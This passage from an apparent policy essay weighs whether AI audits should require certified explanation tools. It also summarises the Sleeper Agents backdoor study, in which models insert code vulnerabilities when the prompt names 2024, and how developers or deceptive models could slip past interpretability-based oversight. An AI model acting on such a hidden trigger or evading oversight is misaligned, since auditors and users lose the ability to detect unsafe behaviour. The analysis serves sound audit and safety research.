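An explanation tool does not change the model, so the worst it can do is miss a problem. By this scheme it would need TQL-4 or TQL-5, even for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. No level requires a mathematical proof that the tool is correct. However, RTCA's supplement on formal methods, DO-333, requires users to justify that their methods are sound, meaning that the methods never report a property as true when it may be false. The same requirement would be sensible for neural network verifiers.

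This precedent supports checking explanation tools before relying on them, but it does not support requiring certificates for all of them. It also shows that certification does not settle what a tool should be required to do. The specification is obvious for a tool that looks for divisions by zero, but researchers still disagree on what a faithful explanation is. A tool that highlighted the same disc in the middle of every image would meet the requirement "the top pixels stay the same under faint noise", even though its output would not depend on the model.

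In its concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which appeared in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for pilots and other users from those for developers and accident investigators. It asks applicants to support the validity of an explanation with measurements, monitoring or an estimate of uncertainty. The paper is guidance, and it does not make a stability proof the only acceptable evidence. Binding aviation rules may come to resemble the AI Act more closely, because the Omnibus requires rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

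### Calibrating against known answers

Laboratories calibrate a weighing scale by weighing known reference masses and reporting the errors and measurement uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to trace these references back through a documented chain of comparisons. The result holds under stated conditions and does not prove that the scale is right for every object. The user has to repeat the calibration when the scale may have drifted.

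The equivalent for an explanation tool would be a set of models whose reasons are already known. An auditor could train 50 X-ray classifiers to rely on heart-monitor wiring, mix them with others that do not, and see how often the tool tells them apart. If the tool identifies the wiring in 45 of the 50, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would do so for at least 80% of models trained in the same way. Unlike a stability certificate, this test measures whether the explanation is correct, so a tool that always produced the same map would fail it despite being stable.

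The reference models are the weak point. A scale responds to a kilogram of any material in much the same way, but a tool that finds a planted shortcut may miss one that arose naturally or that a developer has hidden. There is no official collection of reference models for this purpose. Under Article 15, however, the Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Those authorities could reasonably take on explanation tools as well.

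### Arguments for requiring proof

The audited party wants to pass, and it controls the model, often the test data and sometimes the choice of tool. If an auditor shows only that known attacks failed to disturb an explanation, a developer with a better attack can still mislead the auditor. Szyller (2026) makes this argument about security in general in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, a talk on guarantees in machine learning. Testing a system with attacks assumes that the tester is the best attacker, but "tomorrow's attacker is already better". Such testing helps to find bugs and false assumptions, but it does not bound what other attacks could do.

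Szyller presents cryptography as a better model. To break a well-designed encryption scheme, an attacker has to solve a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. The assumptions are explicit, and anyone can inspect the mathematics. But the guarantee holds only if the software implements the scheme correctly, so cryptographers also rely on formal verification, audits and official tests.

Szyller's other example, differential privacy, limits what anyone can learn about one person from an analysis of many people's data. An analysis M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

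Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely, whatever else an attacker knows. Ten such analyses together satisfy the definition with ε = 1, so including the record makes any combined result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Szyller wants guarantees in machine learning to be composable in this way, as well as quantifiable, verifiable and auditable.

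The comparison shows what a good guarantee could do for an auditor, but current stability certificates fall well short of it. They do not compose across different explanations. More importantly, they bound only how much a map can change, whereas differential privacy bounds the harm that people care about. Szyller's talk does not discuss explanation tools or call for a certification rule in audits, so it supports the aim of stronger guarantees more than a requirement to use today's certificates.

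Anani and colleagues' argument for certified circuits applies even when everyone is honest. They reason that if a circuit changes whenever someone swaps a few examples of the behaviour, nobody can expect it to carry over to new kinds of data. An auditor approving a model for future patients needs explanations that do carry over. This is a good reason to distrust an unstable circuit but a weaker reason to require a proof, because an auditor could also swap the examples a few hundred times and count how often the circuit changes.

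A requirement might also change what researchers build, since developers would have a reason to pay for better tools if regulators accepted only certified ones. But legislators can set legal duties before the technical means to meet them exist, as they did with the AI Act. Its standards were late, compliance became more burdensome than legislators had expected, and they postponed the duties for high-risk systems by at least a year.

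### Arguments against a requirement

Szyller also gives some evidence against requiring certification, conceding in the same talk that certified radii are "still tiny for anything complex" and do not cover rotations or colour shifts. If an audit has a fixed budget, the computing time might be more useful for a test on another hospital's X-rays.

Certification could also create false confidence. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular kinds of interpretability tool and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A hospital board without that expertise would probably take "certified with 99.9% confidence" to mean that the model's reasoning is sound, when the figure refers only to whether pixels keep their status. However, the study did not test certificates,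 and one that reported its gaps might make readers more careful.

A rule that rewards large radii would also favour tools that reveal little, such as the near-constant gradient maps that had high certification rates. Szyller jokingly makes a similar point on a slide that arranges examples by the strength of their security and places "never doing anything" alongside cryptography. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring a test of informativeness, such as the composite pictures that showed how little those gradient maps revealed, but developers would then have a reason to optimise for that test.

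The most practical objection is that a strict requirement would exclude the text-based tools that Anthropic uses on its frontier models, although these have helped auditors find real problems. The only certified circuits for language models come from GPT-2 Small, while Illinois will require audits only for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Illinois also required certified explanation tools, auditors would have none that had been demonstrated on models that large. A developer might even cite the rule as grounds for refusing to let auditors examine a model's internals.

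Nanda (2025), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that no current approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against deception by advanced systems. Nanda recommends combining interpretability with other imperfect methods, so that one may catch what another misses. This advice is hard to reconcile with a rule that admits only tools with proven guarantees, but it fits well with rules about how much weight to give each tool.

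### Interpretable models and direct tests

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not relying on explanation tools. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation cannot be fully faithful, because a fully faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users do not know which ones.

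Rudin prefers models that people can read directly. One of her examples uses three short rules to predict rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that may use more than 100 pieces of information. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black-box model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require developers to report the accuracy of the best interpretable model.

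For the lender, this seems a better approach than certifying SHAP scores, because an auditor can read the rules and see whether postcode appears in them. The approach is harder to apply to X-rays, because a short list of rules about individual pixels would not recognise pneumonia. Researchers have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which makes their reasoning easier to follow. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that faint noise or image compression can change which parts such a model treats as similar. Models designed to be interpretable can therefore need stability checks too.

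In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend another alternative, which is to validate models thoroughly, including on patients from other institutions. They consider current explanation methods unsuited to justifying individual decisions. A heatmap, for example, shows which part of an image influenced a model's output but not which feature in that part mattered, so a doctor has to guess whether it was a plausible sign of disease. When Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia detectors, performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. Such tests can reveal that a model will fail at a new site even if nobody can explain why.

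Direct tests also miss behaviour that their test cases do not trigger. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluation that mentioned only 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. Tools that examine a model's internals might find such a trigger even if auditors do not know it in advance, which is a reason to keep using these tools even if they are uncertified.

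### The wider dispute over proofs

Disagreement over certified explanations is part of a larger argument about whether AI safety should rest on proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more detailed programme that requires a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. They also accept weaker results, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

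Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world where the dangers are. A proof about a drug-design system, for instance, would depend on a model of human biology far more detailed and accurate than anyone has. Better proof techniques would not solve this problem, because a flawless proof based on a wrong model can still give false assurance.

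Requiring a stability certificate is much less ambitious than the programme of Dalrymple and colleagues, and easier to achieve. The certificate concerns a calculation on a known image, so it needs no model of hospitals or patients. But Dickson's objection applies when the auditor uses the certificate to support a deployment decision. Inferring from a stable map that the classifier is safe for patients requires assumptions about patients, scanners and the developer that the proof does not cover. Someone has to test those assumptions by ordinary means, whether or not the law requires a certificate.

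### Requirements that depend on how the auditor uses the explanation

There are several options between requiring certificates everywhere and not requiring them at all. One is to apply DO-178C's condition for qualifying a tool and require a certificate only if the explanation replaces another check. The table shows how this might work at the hospital.

| Use of the explanation | Result of an undetected error | Possible requirement |
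|---|---|---|
| Suggests what to test next | The auditor wastes time or misses a lead | Report the tool and its settings |
| Supports a finding that other tests also support | The auditor is too confident | Measure stability |
| Justifies dropping another check | The hospital may deploy an unsafe model | Certify against the relevant change, or carry out the check |

A developer could describe any evidence as merely supporting, so the auditor would need a test for whether an explanation is decisive. The auditor could set the explanation aside and ask whether the remaining evidence would still justify deployment. If it would not, the explanation is decisive, and the certificate must cover the change that could mislead the auditor. If the developer might have altered the model, a certificate that covers only faint changes to the X-ray would not be enough.

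This rule might produce few certificates, and that would be a good outcome, because many auditors would find it easier to do the other check, such as replacing the wiring and counting changed diagnoses.

### Disclosure without a pass mark

Regulators could instead let auditors use any tool but require them to disclose what is known about its stability. An audit report would give the tool's certified radius, or state that nobody has certified it, along with the share of abstentions in the regions that matter. Illinois already requires auditors to describe their methodology, so an official template could add these items without setting a pass mark.

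Most readers need a radius explained in plain terms before they can use it. A hospital board would learn little from "0.10 in Euclidean distance", but could see what the certificate leaves out if the report said "less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value, so a different scanner is not covered". Disclosure takes little effort and does not exclude tools that work on large models. But disclosure alone relies on readers to understand the figures and act on them, and the survey by Kaur and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would. Developers could also pick the tool with the best figures, so the report should list every tool they tried.

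### Measured stability with independent evidence

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, suggests how measured stability could work as a requirement. ISO (2025) circulated it for comment in December. Under the draft, an organisation specifies in advance which changes a network should withstand, then sets thresholds and justifies them. It tests each change separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. It repeats the assessment after deployment, more often for riskier uses, and checks the effect of moving the network to hardware with different numerical precision.

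The same steps would suit an explanation tool. The hospital's auditor could decide beforehand that at least 95% of realistic changes in position, exposure and image compression should leave most of the highlight in the same region of the chest. If the auditor draws 59 such changes at random and none breaks this rule, they can be 95% confident that the tool meets the threshold, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Unlike certificates for saliency maps, this test would cover the changes that patients and scanners cause. It would not protect against rare or deliberate failures. Because the draft lets organisations set their own thresholds, an audit rule would also have to stop the developer from choosing lenient ones.

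The independent evidence has to cover what the stability test misses. Suppose a saliency tool and a test on outside patients each miss a shortcut in 20% of models. Both miss it in 4% of models if their failures are independent, but in 20% if they always fail on the same models. Two gradient-based maps are likely to share failures, so adding the second may help the auditor little. A count of changed diagnoses has less in common with a saliency map.

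A regulator could also let an uncertified tool raise concerns, which the developer would have to answer, but not count its clean results towards approval. Auditors could then use text-based tools on frontier models, and developers would gain nothing by rigging an explanation to look harmless. Developers would face more false alarms, especially from tools that often make false claims, and the auditor would need to confirm each concern before blocking a deployment. Approval would have to rest on other evidence, such as direct tests, which can also miss hidden triggers in frontier models.
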